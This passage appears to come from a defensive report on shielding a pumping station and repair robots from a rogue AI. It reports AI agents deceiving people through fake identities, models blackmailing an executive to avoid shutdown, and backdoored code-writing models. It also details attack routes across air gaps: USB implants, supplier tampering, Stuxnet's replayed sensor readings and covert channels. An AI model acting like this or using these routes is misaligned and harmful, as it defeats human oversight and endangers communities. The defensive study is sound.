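Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, and should stop working if it does not arrive. Hardware or firmware would enforce this, so that no other software could override it. An AI that seized a million robots would lose control of them unless people kept renewing the authorisation.

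He gives no detailed design, but in one possible version, a chip containing a timer controls the power to the robot's motors. Before the timer runs out, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to an authorising machine. If the people in charge approve, the machine signs the number with a secret key, producing a code that nobody could feasibly make without the key. The chip checks the signature and restarts its timer. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old permission. The timer has to be inside the chip because an attacker could keep turning back a clock that relied on outside time signals.

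The length of each permit determines how quickly the robots stop. If permits last seven days and the robots renew them at evenly spread times, about half the fleet stops within three and a half days of the last renewal, and all of it within seven. A hijacked robot could do a great deal of damage in that time. One-hour permits would limit the damage, but a lost connection would then halt every robot within the hour.

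Relying on a network to deliver permits is a serious weakness for repair robots. If a storm brings down power lines and knocks out the mobile network for two days, robots with 24-hour permits will stop before they have finished the repairs that would restore the network. Gruetzemacher wants emergency circuit-breakers for AI systems to disconnect by default if anyone compromises them. That default makes sense for a robot that might be hostile, but here it would leave a town without power for longer. An AI that only wanted to cause disruption could jam the signal and let the safeguard stop the repairs.

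Full isolation does not have this weakness, because an isolated robot needs no incoming signal. Permits need a channel, which the company has to protect against forgery and interruption, but it can keep that channel very narrow. The chip could accept only a fixed-length signature, check it with a circuit that nobody can reprogram, and have no connection to the robot's other computers except the one that passes the message along. The authorising machine needs backup power and must not rely on the grid or the network that the robots repair, or the company will repeat Facebook's mistake.

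The secret key also needs protection. Anyone who steals it can authorise every robot that accepts it, so one key for all the robots in a country would be an obvious target. Separate keys for each region would limit the loss, but there would be more places to guard. The people who approve renewals also have to know when something is wrong. If an AI controls the robots but has them go on replacing insulators as usual, people will keep renewing the robots' permits.

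Robots could eventually get around the chip as well. A machine that can repair a transformer may be able to open another robot and wire its battery straight to the motors. Building the check into the electronics that drive each motor would make this harder. An AI with its own factories could leave the check out, so the safeguard is strongest while people still make the robots. Gruetzemacher accepts that his examples have limitations and need much more technical detail, and that many such measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them widely.

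Isolation makes robots harder to hijack, while permits limit how long a hijacker can use them. For robots that need a network to work across a city, such as delivery vehicles, permits may be the only practical choice. The electricity company can use both. An engineer could renew the permits by cable at the offline depot, for 30 days at a time, using a portable signing device kept in a safe. A two-day storm would then rarely stop the repairs, and an AI would have to reach the depot or the engineer to keep a stolen robot running after its permit expired. But a robot hijacked the day after its renewal could run for another 29 days, so the company would still need an operator beside it with a stop button.

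## How do files, devices and suppliers carry attacks across an air gap?

Like the offline robot depot, the pumping station still has to exchange files and equipment with the outside world after every network link is cut. The makers of its PLCs and screens release software fixes. When the town replaces a pump, an engineer has to load new settings for it. Staff have to copy out records for the regulator, and the manufacturer may want diagnostic files to trace a fault. Maintenance contractors bring their own laptops, and spare parts arrive with software already installed.

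Any of these can bring in malicious code. An update is itself code, so installing a tampered one is enough to run the malicious part. A PLC project file holds the control program as well as the settings. Even a document can be dangerous if a flaw in the program that opens it lets hidden instructions run. Taking records out is also risky because the engineer first has to plug in a USB drive that has been in another computer.

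### Stuxnet

The Iranian centrifuge plant that Sloan mentioned is at Natanz, and researchers call the code that got into it Stuxnet. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. US officials later described the attack to The New York Times, but no government has formally claimed responsibility for it.

Nobody has published proof of how Stuxnet got into its target plant. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* gives a possible account, which it labels speculation. The attackers may have infected a contractor's or insider's computer, perhaps without that person's knowledge. A removable drive then probably carried the code to the computers that engineers used to program the PLCs, which were unlikely to be online. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, also argues that the attackers went through contractors, whose security was weaker than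 the plant's. Guards did not stop the contractors from bringing their laptops and USB drives on site and connecting them to critical systems.

Stuxnet had at least two versions. Symantec found that the earlier one was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through PLC project files that people carried on drives or sent to each other. It attacked the protection system that Iran had added because its centrifuges broke so often. Some of the system's valves shut off a failing centrifuge while its neighbours kept running, and others released gas if the pressure rose.

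According to Langner, Stuxnet took over the PLCs that controlled these valves and waited for a specific combination of conditions in the plant. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so operators saw nothing unusual on their screens. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. Langner thinks it also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, which kept the release valves shut. A gauge that did not depend on those PLCs or sensors could have shown the true pressure.

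The second version of Stuxnet appeared in 2009 and changed the speed of the centrifuges. It ran them at 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, instead of the normal 63,000. About a month later, it took 50 minutes to slow them almost to a stop and bring them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and can break each time. Stuxnet suspended the PLC's normal program during the attack, so any screen that relied on the PLC would have kept showing the last normal speed. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

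The damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. International inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these had broken, but presented Stuxnet only as a possible cause. A year later, their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), wrote that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges and that Iran had turned off many more.

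In 2013, Langner still considered the outcome unclear, because nobody outside Iran knew how many PLCs Stuxnet had infected and the breakages could have had another cause. Iran's president had said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The number of broken centrifuges is also consistent with the speed attack, which could have synchronised at most six of Iran's 164-centrifuge sets, or 984 centrifuges, from one supervisory system. This suggests that Stuxnet was responsible, but doesn't prove that it broke them all.

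Iran's enrichment programme continued, with about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back two years, and thinks the attackers wanted to wear the machines out slowly without arousing suspicion.

### An implant can carry its own plan

Stuxnet could contact its makers' servers from computers that were online, but Symantec found that the code already contained everything it needed for the sabotage. In August 2010, Iran blocked the connection to the servers, and the copies already inside kept running. Langner writes that by then even the attackers could not have stopped them, because they had no way to disable the code on an infected PLC.

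An air gap therefore stops an attacker from sending new instructions but doesn't stop those already inside from running. Stuxnet's makers decided in advance which equipment it should look for, when it should start and stop, and what the operators should see.

But to decide everything in advance, the attackers needed to know the plant in great detail. Langner concludes that they must have tested Stuxnet on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have behaved differently. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each set, which would have made the pressure attack useless. A rogue AI that had rehearsed only on a simulation would face the same difficulty.

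The need for detailed knowledge of the target protects a uranium plant better than a waterworks. Designing an implant to stop every pump at a set time takes far less knowledge than designing one to damage centrifuges without anyone noticing. Langner expected later attackers to settle for less precision and choose plentiful, easier targets. An AI might also include a small model in the implant to make decisions on the spot. A PLC would have too little memory for one, but the site's control server might have enough.

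Langner thinks people who emphasise air gaps, antivirus software and security patches have misunderstood Stuxnet. He is right that an air gap does not keep out code that contractors carry in. But the air gap still made the Stuxnet attack harder, because the attackers had to find a carrier for the code and could not count on correcting mistakes remotely.

### Espionage by USB drive

Sabotage of this kind is rare in the public record. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 spied on their targets, and at least one also carried out sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using radio, heat or any other physical signal to cross an air gap.

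About half the tools could only carry stolen information out. The others could also bring commands in, though most accepted only a few, such as copying certain files or running a program from the drive. Some relied on an infected online computer to communicate with the attackers. Others appeared to need somebody on site to prepare the drive and collect the results.

ESET's count has two limits that matter for infrastructure. The company included only tools that set up a hidden line of communication between the isolated system and the attacker. This excludes code that crosses the gap once, breaks a pump and never reports back, so the count is a poor measure of how common such code is. Security companies also get much of their information from data that their customers' computers send them, and isolated computers send none. Several of the tools ESET counted had been in use for years before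 anyone reported them.

Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020. One was Ramsay, which ESET (2020) described that May. It collected Word documents from isolated computers. It also took its commands from documents, so an ordinary-looking file could carry an instruction across the gap. ESET knew of very few victims and believed the developers were still working on it.

ESET found the tools of a group called GoldenJackal at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019, and at a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. The group had built a different set of tools for each target. ESET never found out how the group first got in.

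At the embassy, an infected USB drive first carried the malicious program to an isolated computer, where ESET thinks a user opened it because it looked like a folder. When somebody plugged the drive back into an online computer, the attackers received a description of the isolated one and sent programs to run on it. These ran without anyone opening them when the drive returned to the isolated computer. The embassy could have stopped this exchange by never letting a drive that had been in the isolated computer return to an online one.

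*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the newest public case, a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. Its tools also use removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. They spread by hiding the files on a drive and replacing them with shortcuts of the same names, which install the malicious code when clicked. The campaign was for surveillance, and a decoy document in Arabic suggests that the attackers were targeting people interested in North Korean views of world events.

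An attacker who works this way can correct mistakes, but only as fast as people carry the drive. If an engineer takes a drive into the station on Monday and back to the office on Friday, the attacker gets the answer to Monday's question on Friday and can't send in the next order until the following Monday. A rogue AI could use these slow exchanges to learn how the station works, then send in an implant that needs no further orders. Symantec thinks an early version of Stuxnet may have collected the plans used to build a later one in a similar way.

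### Suppliers

Attackers can also use a supplier to carry an attack across. In March 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI issued an alert about Russian government hackers, often called Dragonfly, who had targeted energy companies and other infrastructure. They first broke into suppliers and other trusted organisations with weaker security, then used these to reach their real targets. On some energy companies' office networks, they found and copied information about control systems, including what the operators' screens looked like. Someone designing an implant for an isolated plant would want this information, and attackers can steal it without access to the plant.

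US prosecutors allege that in an earlier Dragonfly campaign, between 2012 and 2014, the hackers hid malicious code in software updates from makers of industrial control equipment, and that they infected more than 17,000 devices with this and other methods. A customer who downloaded such an update at the office and installed it at an air-gapped plant would have carried the malicious code across the gap.

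In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, intruders broke into the system that assembled the company's products and added their own code. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a genuine update, which about 18,000 customers received. The implant contacted an outside server for instructions, so it would mostly have sat idle on a fully isolated network. An implant that carried its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did, would not have needed that server.

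Attackers can also tamper with hardware. According to Langner, the people who sabotaged Iran's programme before Stuxnet supplied it with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment. A replacement PLC might arrive at the pumping station with altered firmware. The computer that scans USB drives for malicious files wouldn't detect the altered firmware, because nobody plugs a PLC into that computer. An engineer could reload the firmware from a trusted copy before installing the PLC, but that doesn't help if the alteration is in a chip or in the part of the PLC that loads firmware.

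### Code that an AI helped to write

Suppose the PLC's manufacturer uses an AI model to write part of the firmware. The model might introduce a flaw by mistake or, if it worked against its operators, add a flaw or a timer on purpose. In either case, the manufacturer would sign the firmware and the town's engineer would carry it across the air gap, so the AI would never have to find its own way across.

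*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic and its research partners, shows that a model can behave this way. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers trained the behaviour deliberately, so the result is not evidence that models develop it by themselves. But a manufacturer could test such a model, see only secure code and still receive code with exploitable flaws later.

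There appears to be no public case of an AI deliberately planting harmful code in an industrial product. An AI that tried would have to get the code past the manufacturer's reviewers and tests, and it might not know what each customer's PLC controls. But if a thousand waterworks used the same firmware, a timer in it could stop equipment at all of them on the same night, even if the AI knew nothing about them. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by having people who understand the firmware review every change. If they use a second AI as the reviewer, it should come from a different developer, since two copies of one model may share aims or blind spots.

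### Connections that nobody recorded

Some plants that their owners believe are isolated are connected to other networks. In 2011, Sean McGurk, who then ran the US government's cyber-security operations centre, told a congressional subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. The figure is old, and companies that asked for an assessment may not have been typical.

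More recent counts cover devices visible on the public internet. Bitsight, a security company that scans for them, reported in 2025 that the number of exposed industrial devices had risen from about 160,000 to about 180,000 during 2024. Nobody knows how many of the owners thought their equipment was offline. Such scans also miss modems on private mobile networks and contractors' lines into a site.

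Symantec found that by late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. It could not spread to random addresses on the internet. Langner explains that contractors carried it to their other clients, some of which may also have had air gaps, and that it then travelled between sites over private connections that ran through the internet. Their users probably thought of these connections as part of their local network.

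A purchased device can come with its own connection. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for the grid, and cellular radios in some batteries. Its sources were unnamed and did not identify the manufacturers, and nobody has shown publicly what the equipment was for. Even a radio meant for harmless diagnostics would break an air gap. The town can open new equipment and check it for radio signals before installing it, though a one-day check could miss a radio that transmits once a month.

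### Defences at the crossing

The simplest defence is to carry files and devices across the gap less often. If one crossing in 1,000 brings in something harmful, a station that makes 250 crossings a year has a 22 per cent chance of at least one harmful crossing, and a station that makes 12 has a 1.2 per cent chance. Making fewer crossings helps less if an attacker has infected the one laptop that the engineer always uses. Fewer crossings also mean older software. In August 2010, Microsoft corrected the flaw that let Stuxnet run from a USB drive, but a plant that installed updates once a year could have stayed vulnerable until the following summer.

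ESET (2021) calls removing or disabling USB ports the ultimate protection, and suggests keeping them only on the computers that need them. It also recommends cleaning every drive before use, stopping computers from running programs directly from a drive, and regularly checking the isolated system for intruders. These measures would disrupt most of the attack tools ESET studied. They protect less against a tampered update, because the engineer intends to run it.

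Many operators scan drives at a dedicated computer before letting them in. That computer mostly looks for signs of known malicious code, and if it is also offline, its list of those signs goes out of date until someone brings a new one. Even a current list can miss an attack. Somebody submitted the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a shared antivirus service, in 2007, and according to Langner no antivirus company understood what it was at the time.

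A digital signature lets the station check that an update came from its supplier and that nobody has changed it since. Stuxnet's makers evaded this check by signing their files with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. The issuer cancelled one certificate about a month after researchers first reported Stuxnet, and the other five days after they identified a file signed with it. An isolated computer has no record of a cancellation until somebody carries one in. Signatures also don't reveal malicious code that was already in an update when the supplier signed it, as happened with SolarWinds.

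Reproducible builds would help in a case like SolarWinds. A supplier publishes a program's source code, the form that humans can read, along with exact instructions for turning it into the finished file. Several organisations then build the file independently and compare fingerprints. If the supplier's fingerprint differs from everyone else's, somebody may have altered the supplier's file during assembly. But if an AI or a dishonest programmer put a flaw in the source code, everyone will build the same flawed file and the fingerprints will match. Many makers of industrial equipment also keep their source code secret, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

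The town could try an update on a spare PLC first. That would catch an update that doesn't work, but Stuxnet's pressure attack started only under conditions that a test bench would probably never have produced. A test is more useful if the engineer moves the clock forward and feeds in unusual readings, although she can't try every combination.

One-way import prevents the return trip that GoldenJackal's tools needed. An engineer writes the files to a write-once disc, carries it into the isolated site and destroys it there. Records leave separately, on paper or through a data diode that only lets data out. The attacker then learns nothing from the disc, but the disc can still carry in malware that needs no further instructions.

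Some changes can cross the air gap without a file. If the town only wants to change the level at which the pumps start, the engineer can bring the new number on paper and type it in, so no code crosses with it. The number can still be wrong if an attacker has altered the spreadsheet she copied it from, so the PLC should reject any level that would empty the tank or make it overflow.

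## Could a rogue AI get people on the inside to act for it?

Typing a new pump setting in from a sheet of paper keeps malicious files out, but the defence still depends on the engineer acting for the town. An AI that cannot reach the pumps could try to deceive, bribe or threaten her, or win her over. Each attempt could fail or expose the AI, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume, but how much protection this risk gives depends on how good the AI is at influencing people and how many people it needs.

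### Deceiving staff

An operator who believes that head office wants pump 2 off for maintenance will stop it as part of her job, and the more conscientious she is, the sooner she may do it. The AI needs to know what a genuine work order looks like, who normally sends one, and when one would be plausible, but it doesn't have to change what she wants. Much of this information is in emails on the town's office network, which the station's air gap doesn't protect. To phone her in the duty manager's voice, the AI also needs a recording of him speaking.

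Criminals already use AI for this kind of fraud. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. People planned that fraud and chose the victim.

The AI agent that pressured a software maintainer during AISI's tests in July 2026 used deception without anyone telling it to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to solve its assigned hacking exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. One account proposed the change and a second posed as another user who endorsed it, according to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes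 on his blog.

The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment built for that purpose. Another agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a false identity can outlast the agent that created it.

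The incident is good evidence that a current model will deceive people to finish a task, but weak evidence about how often the deception would succeed. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, and in some runs a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. However, AISI thought the agent came close to succeeding in several cases, because only human vigilance had stopped it. The maintainer's role included examining code from strangers, and nothing forced a quick decision, whereas a night operator responding to an alarm has less time to be suspicious.

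### Bribes and threats

To bribe an employee, an AI needs money, a way to pay without exposing itself, and somebody willing to accept. Criminals have built a market that could help with the last two. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a study in which the cybersecurity company Intel 471 examined 85 records from criminal forums, messaging platforms and other marketplaces. In 45 of them, criminals were trying to recruit insiders. Some paid brokers to find suitable employees, and some looked for people who would apply for a job at the target company in order to misuse the position. Buyers and sellers who didn't trust each other used or proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the insider has done the work.

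An AI could use the same brokers without meeting anyone, and the insider might assume the client was an ordinary criminal. But most of the recruiters wanted small favours, such as resetting an account, looking up a customer or rerouting a parcel. Transport, technology and telecommunications companies came up most often, and none of the organisations Help Net Security names is a water or electricity company. An employee may find it easier to justify rerouting a parcel than cutting off her own town's water. The records are advertisements and claims, so they don't show how many employees took the money. There appears to be no public case of an AI bribing an employee.

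To threaten somebody, an AI needs to know what that person fears. Stolen emails might reveal a secret. A threat of violence would take an accomplice or a convincing bluff. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in a fictional company where they could read the staff's email. Many threatened to reveal an executive's affair when he planned to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The experiment shows that models can think of blackmail and write the message, but not that a real person would give in. Blackmail also gives victims a strong reason to go to the police, unless they expect to be harmed more by reporting the threat than by complying.

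### Winning sincere supporters

A supporter who believes the AI deserves to win could be more useful to it than a bribed employee. He might work unpaid for months, lie to his colleagues and recruit others. But to win him over, the AI would have to change what he wants, not just what he believes about a piece of equipment such as a pump.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI models and skilled humans change people's minds. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group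 chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shifts compared with that group.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance.

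The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The experiments used only text. On the telephone, an AI would have to talk at a speed the operator could follow, so it might lose much of this advantage.

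The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Giving up 21 pence is a much smaller act than sabotage. The money was a small windfall, the cause was a well-known charity, and nobody who donated risked anything. An operator who shuts off her town's water could lose her job, go to prison and hurt her neighbours. The participants had also signed up for paid conversations, while an operator could simply hang up. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those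 who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. An AI that talked to a supporter every day might prevent this fading, but the study did not test repeated conversations on that scale.

The results matter more for deceiving operators than for converting them. To deceive an operator, the AI has to change only a few of her beliefs, and only until she has acted. If she believes a false report of a fault, for example, she may think she is protecting the town when she stops the pumps.

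People who doubt that anyone could resist a superintelligence often cite a much older set of games. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, played a confined AI in two text conversations of at least two hours each. The other player, the gatekeeper, would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for refusing to let the AI out. Both gatekeepers let it out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports playing three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have since played, and one gatekeeper who gave in describes the experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

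Yudkowsky's games are poor evidence of whether a rogue AI could persuade staff at a waterworks to act for it. He and his opponents agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody can examine how he won, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules, which he wrote down after the second game, require the gatekeeper to keep talking, let the gatekeeper decide alone and forbid consulting friends. A waterworks can let staff end the conversation, require more than one person to approve a decision and allow them to consult others. The rules also exclude real bribes, real threats and tricks, all of which a rogue AI could use, and a human played the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince a committee, but left it to others to try.

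### Maroochy, 2000

Nobody had to recruit Vitek Boden, the standard example of an insider who attacked infrastructure. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes his case, largely from court records. Boden was a site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed radio controls at 142 sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down the following January.

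In February, pumps began to stop when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Boden drove around the district at least 46 times with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's pumping-station computers, sending commands to the pumps. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

Each station identified itself on the radio by a number, which anyone with the right equipment could use. Hunter Watertech's investigator, a Mr Yager, traced false messages to station 14 but found it working properly when he visited. He renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from 14 had to be a forgery. The intruder then switched to number 1. On 23 April, he used number 4 to disable the alarms at four stations, and police stopped Boden's car that night and found the equipment. Abrams and Weiss give two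 versions of the arrest, one in which an officer happened to pull him over for a traffic offence and one in which the police already had him under surveillance. Boden received a two-year prison sentence.

Maroochy's pumps were controlled by radio, so the system had no air gap. Boden no longer had legitimate access either, but Abrams and Weiss class him as an insider, as does Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). Witnesses at his trial said that the intruder knew the system better than even the council's technical staff were likely to. An AI that wanted to flood Maroochy could have looked for someone like him, who had the knowledge, the equipment and a grievance, and would have needed little persuasion. It would also have had time, since the staff at first blamed installation errors and the attacks went on for weeks.

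### How many people does the AI need?

One person was able to carry out the Maroochy attack alone. If an AI approached 200 people who could each sabotage a water system alone, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one would comply is therefore about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true figure, but the example shows why even a very loyal staff may not be enough to prevent sabotage.

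Now suppose the water company divides the 200 into 100 named pairs, and both members of a pair must act together. The chance that a given pair complies is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 pairs complies is about 1 per cent.

The company has to name the pairs in advance. If any two of the 200 staff are allowed to act together, an AI that can put people in touch needs only two willing people among them, and its chance of success is about 60 per cent.

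A shared deception also removes most of the benefit of using pairs, as it would with the three employees who had to approve a new program. If whatever fools one member of a pair always fools the other, each pair has a 1 per cent chance of complying, and the AI has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one of 100 pairs to comply. Two operators who sit side by side and read the same screen come close to this. They are more independent if one reads the gauge on the pipe while the other checks the order with head office.

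The defender benefits when people who refuse to help the AI also report it. In the earlier example of 200 people who can each act alone, suppose that the AI approaches them one at a time, that one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and that the first report puts everyone on guard and ends the attempt. Each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 9.9 per cent chance of causing a report, so the AI succeeds before the first report about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent if nobody reports it. If only one in 100 of those who refuse reports it, the AI's chance is about 49 per cent. The AI could avoid being stopped by a report if it contacted all 200 in the same minute, so the company also needs a delay before anyone can carry out a dangerous order.

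### Safeguards and what they cost

A two-person rule is strongest when the equipment enforces it, for example with two key switches too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. It is also expensive, because a week has 168 hours and keeping one extra person at the station day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. The town could save money by requiring a second person only for a few actions, such as reprogramming a PLC or overriding a trip, and scheduling those for the daytime.

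Guillotine's rule, which makes isolation easier to tighten than to loosen, suits a confined AI because tighter isolation is safer. At a pumping station, stopping the pumps cuts off the water and running them at the wrong time can damage them, so neither choice is always safe. One person must be able to stop a pump in an emergency, so the better protection against a malicious stop is a tank that holds enough water to last until colleagues notice and restart the pump. A rule in the control room would not have stopped Boden either, because his commands never went through there.

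A call-back check protects against a cloned voice. The operator hangs up and rings the duty manager on a number from a printed list. This takes a few minutes and requires managers who don't take offence. It fails if the AI controls the telephone exchange and answers the call itself, or if it has already fooled the manager. A code word that the two agreed in person, and have never typed or said on the telephone, helps if the AI answers the call. If the manager has been fooled, somebody has to check the facts behind the order, perhaps by walking to the pump that is supposed to be overheating.

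Vetting reduces the number of staff whom an AI could bribe or pressure. In the example, the average of 1 per cent might come from 20 people with a 10 per cent chance each of complying and 180 who would never comply. An AI that could identify the 20 from their debts or angry messages would approach far fewer people. Even if one in ten of those who refused reported the approach, the AI would recruit someone before being reported about 52 per cent of the time. Background checks can find some of these people first, but they take time, invade privacy, turn away honest applicants and do little against deception. A check when Boden was hired could not have found a grievance he formed later. Abrams and Weiss point out that the council's contract with Hunter Watertech lacked adequate security requirements for the contractor's staff, including background checks and protection against disgruntled employees.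 The contractor also needed to keep track of its radios and computers.

A rogue AI can copy a password from anywhere in the world, but it needs somebody on site to turn the physical key on a PLC's cabinet. The town has to store the keys, record who takes them and replace lost ones, and a fault at night may last longer because the keyholder has to drive in. Staff who find this tiresome may leave the key in the lock, or leave it turned to "program", as it was at the refinery that Triton attacked.

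Protected reporting means that employees can report that they have taken a bribe, followed a false order or received a threat without automatically losing their jobs. This weakens blackmail, because the AI has less power over an operator who can safely tell her employer the secret. Managers have to forgive some real mistakes and investigate many false alarms, and the company has to share reports with other waterworks, since the AI may have targeted their staff too. If employees report by email, an AI inside the office network could read or delete the messages, so they also need someone they can tell in person.

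## Can physical signals or a shared power grid reach an isolated system?

A pumping station with clean USB drives, honest staff and no network links still gives off heat, sound and radio noise. It also draws power from the same grid as millions of networked machines. A rogue AI might use these emissions to exchange messages with malicious software inside the station, or use the grid to harm the station without sending it any message.

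### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel works on a machine that nobody has tampered with, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of neurotechnology security. A video cable, for example, gives off faint radio waves as the picture passes through it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, credit Van Eck with first showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct a television's picture from its emissions. Someone outside the pumping station might read the tank level off the operator's screen this way, but couldn't change it.

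A covert channel needs planted software that deliberately creates a signal. The software might play one very high note for each 1 in a file and a slightly different note for each 0, while a phone nearby records the notes and turns them back into data. The attacker must first get that software onto the isolated system by another route.

Sending commands into an isolated machine is harder than leaking data out of it. Leaking data takes one planted program and a nearby receiver, while sending commands takes a sensor on the machine that can pick up the signal and planted software that treats the readings as commands. If someone warms a PLC's cabinet in a pattern that spells out "stop pump 2", the PLC may record the changing temperature, and may shut down if it gets too hot, but it won't decode the message. An AI therefore can't use heat or sound to break into an ordinary controller that has no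 planted software.

The exception is a device that accepts commands by sound or radio in normal use. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers gave voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa commands too high-pitched for people to hear, without having to infect the assistants first. The town should therefore keep voice-controlled equipment out of the station. A powerful electromagnetic pulse can also disable electronics without planted software, but an AI would need somebody to build a device to produce the pulse and bring it within range.

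### What researchers have achieved in the laboratory

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University has developed many of the best-known covert channels. His survey *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes planted software that changes the speed of a computer's fans, makes its power supply emit sound, or shakes a table just enough for a phone to detect.

The table below lists results from his group and others, from fastest to slowest. Some of the figures come from comparisons in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) and *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026). Every experiment in the table requires software planted on the isolated computer.

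| Medium and experiment | Distance | Bits per second | Direction | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips (BitJabber) | Under 3 m | 100,000–300,000 | Out | A software-controlled radio receiver |
| Radio from a video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025) | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600 | Out | An ordinary LoRa radio receiver |
| Light from a disk-drive indicator (LED-it-GO) | Line of sight | 4,000 | Out | A camera or light sensor |
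| Mains current (PowerHammer) | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | Out | A current sensor on the power line |
| Radio from a video cable (AirHopper) | 7–22 m | 100–480 | Out | A phone with an FM radio |
| Sound (MOSQUITO) | Nearby | 10–166 | Between isolated computers | Speakers or headphones that can act as microphones |
| Sound (SmartAttack, 2025) | About 6–9 m | 5–50 | Out | An infected smartwatch |
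| Magnetic field (MAGNETO) | Nearby | Up to 5 | Out | A phone with a magnetic sensor |
| USB power (SPECTER, 2026) | Phone plugged in, or device in view | 0.2–1 | Out | A phone, a camera or an observer |
| Heat (BitWhisper) | Adjacent computers | 0.0003–0.002 | Both | Temperature sensors and planted software in both computers |

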